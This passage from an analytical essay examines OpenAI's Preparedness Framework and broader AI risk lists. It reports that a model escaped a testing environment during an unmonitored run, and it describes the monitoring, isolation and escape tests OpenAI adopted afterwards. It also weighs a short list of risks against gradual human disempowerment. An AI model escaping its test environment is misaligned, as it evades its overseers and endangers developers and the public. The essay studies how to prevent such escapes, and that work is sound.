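The framework also covered the period before release less thoroughly. OpenAI required security controls for High models during development, but it required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, when staff widely use a model for their work. A model that is still being tested may not count as deployed. OpenAI required the full set of safeguards during development only for models that reached the higher "Critical" threshold.

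OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. So OpenAI had identified the hazard but had not prepared for it at the stage where it occurred. Most other compilers of risk lists might also have missed that stage, since only 13% of the risks in the MIT database occur before release. Slattery and colleagues had warned that too much focus on released models could hide dangers that arise during development.

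OpenAI made several changes after the incident. It

- paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold
- isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems
- began to monitor all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which its more capable models use tools
- told staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

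OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the changes as both a reaction to the breach and part of a broader tightening of standards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the framework in August when it found that Astra might already have reached that threshold.

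In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also has its strongest models try to escape the test environment or contact other agents they should be isolated from.

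These changes mainly affect when safeguards apply and how strong they are, not which dangers are on the list. That seems right, because a new category called "escape from testing" would have repeated a warning OpenAI had already written. The test of agents contacting one another is a useful addition because few documents in the MIT database consider risks from several AI systems together.

### The case for a short list

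A developer could respond to both events by tracking all 24 MIT subdomains. The main argument against this is that a threshold is useful only if people act when a model crosses it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, as Critical and then released it only to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). A comparable rule for "decline in employment quality" is hard to imagine, because nobody knows how to test a single model for it or what the developer should do if the model failed.

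More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose each category has a test that wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and the tests are independent. With 3 categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

With 24 categories, it is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

Managers who see a false alarm on most releases will soon learn to overrule the alarms. They could make each test less sensitive, but then it would miss more of the dangerous models.

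Safeguards also take a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that had to build such safeguards for two dozen dangers would probably build weak ones.

A short list can also cover many different disasters if they require the same few abilities. In 2023 OpenAI described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe that it could reasonably imagine. A model would need to be good at hacking to shut down a power grid, steal money to copy itself or sabotage a rival laboratory, so one test of hacking ability could give warning of all three. Common-consequence planning rests on a similar idea.

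This argument supports a short list only if the list includes every necessary tripwire. Persuasion was one of them, by OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. A company that removes persuasion from its list should explain which disasters it no longer thinks possible, or which of the remaining tests would detect them, and OpenAI's explanation in 2025 did neither.

### Harms that build up gradually

The other objection is that some of the largest dangers may not come from any one model. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system stages a coup or seriously malfunctions.

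The argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People therefore have some influence even over institutions that don't care about them, because people can strike, refuse to fight or move away. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from unhappy workers.

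Competition then makes this hard to stop, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose nearly all their influence permanently, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had planned it.

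Critics can reply that voters and owners would have AI systems of their own, which could warn them of the danger and help them resist. People can also keep a great deal of political influence after they stop working, as pensioners do in many countries. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and there is no precedent for a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed. The risk is plausible enough to belong on a list of existential risks, although nobody can estimate its probability reliably.

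The gradual loss of human influence to AI fits badly on a developer's list. It could meet OpenAI's criteria of being plausible, severe and new, and it might count as irremediable because people without influence could not reverse it. But it is not measurable in the way the criteria require. A tester can find out whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but no test of one model can show what thousands of models will do to wages and elections. If each of 200 releases moved 0.25% of all important decisions from people to machines, half of those decisions would have moved by the end, although no single release would have looked alarming.

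The EU Code comes slightly closer, because it lists concentration of power among the things developers should consider when they search for other risks. But each developer still assesses its own model, and can reasonably conclude that the model makes little difference.

Dropping the measurement requirement would not solve this, because a developer with no test has no basis for stopping a release. Someone other than the developer has to be responsible for the danger. A government could track the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how many official decisions no person reviews. It could require developers to supply data on how customers use their models. It would also need to decide in advance what level would lead it to act, and have the power to slow down many companies at once.

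Developers should still keep a second, longer list of dangers that they can't yet test, with an owner and a trigger for each. For the flattering model, the trigger could have been the testers' feeling that something was off. Principles alone are a weak substitute for such a list. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company relies on partly to deal with persuasion, now includes human agency among its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. When OpenAI announced this in October 2026, it said that the models it was already selling did not yet fully reflect the document.
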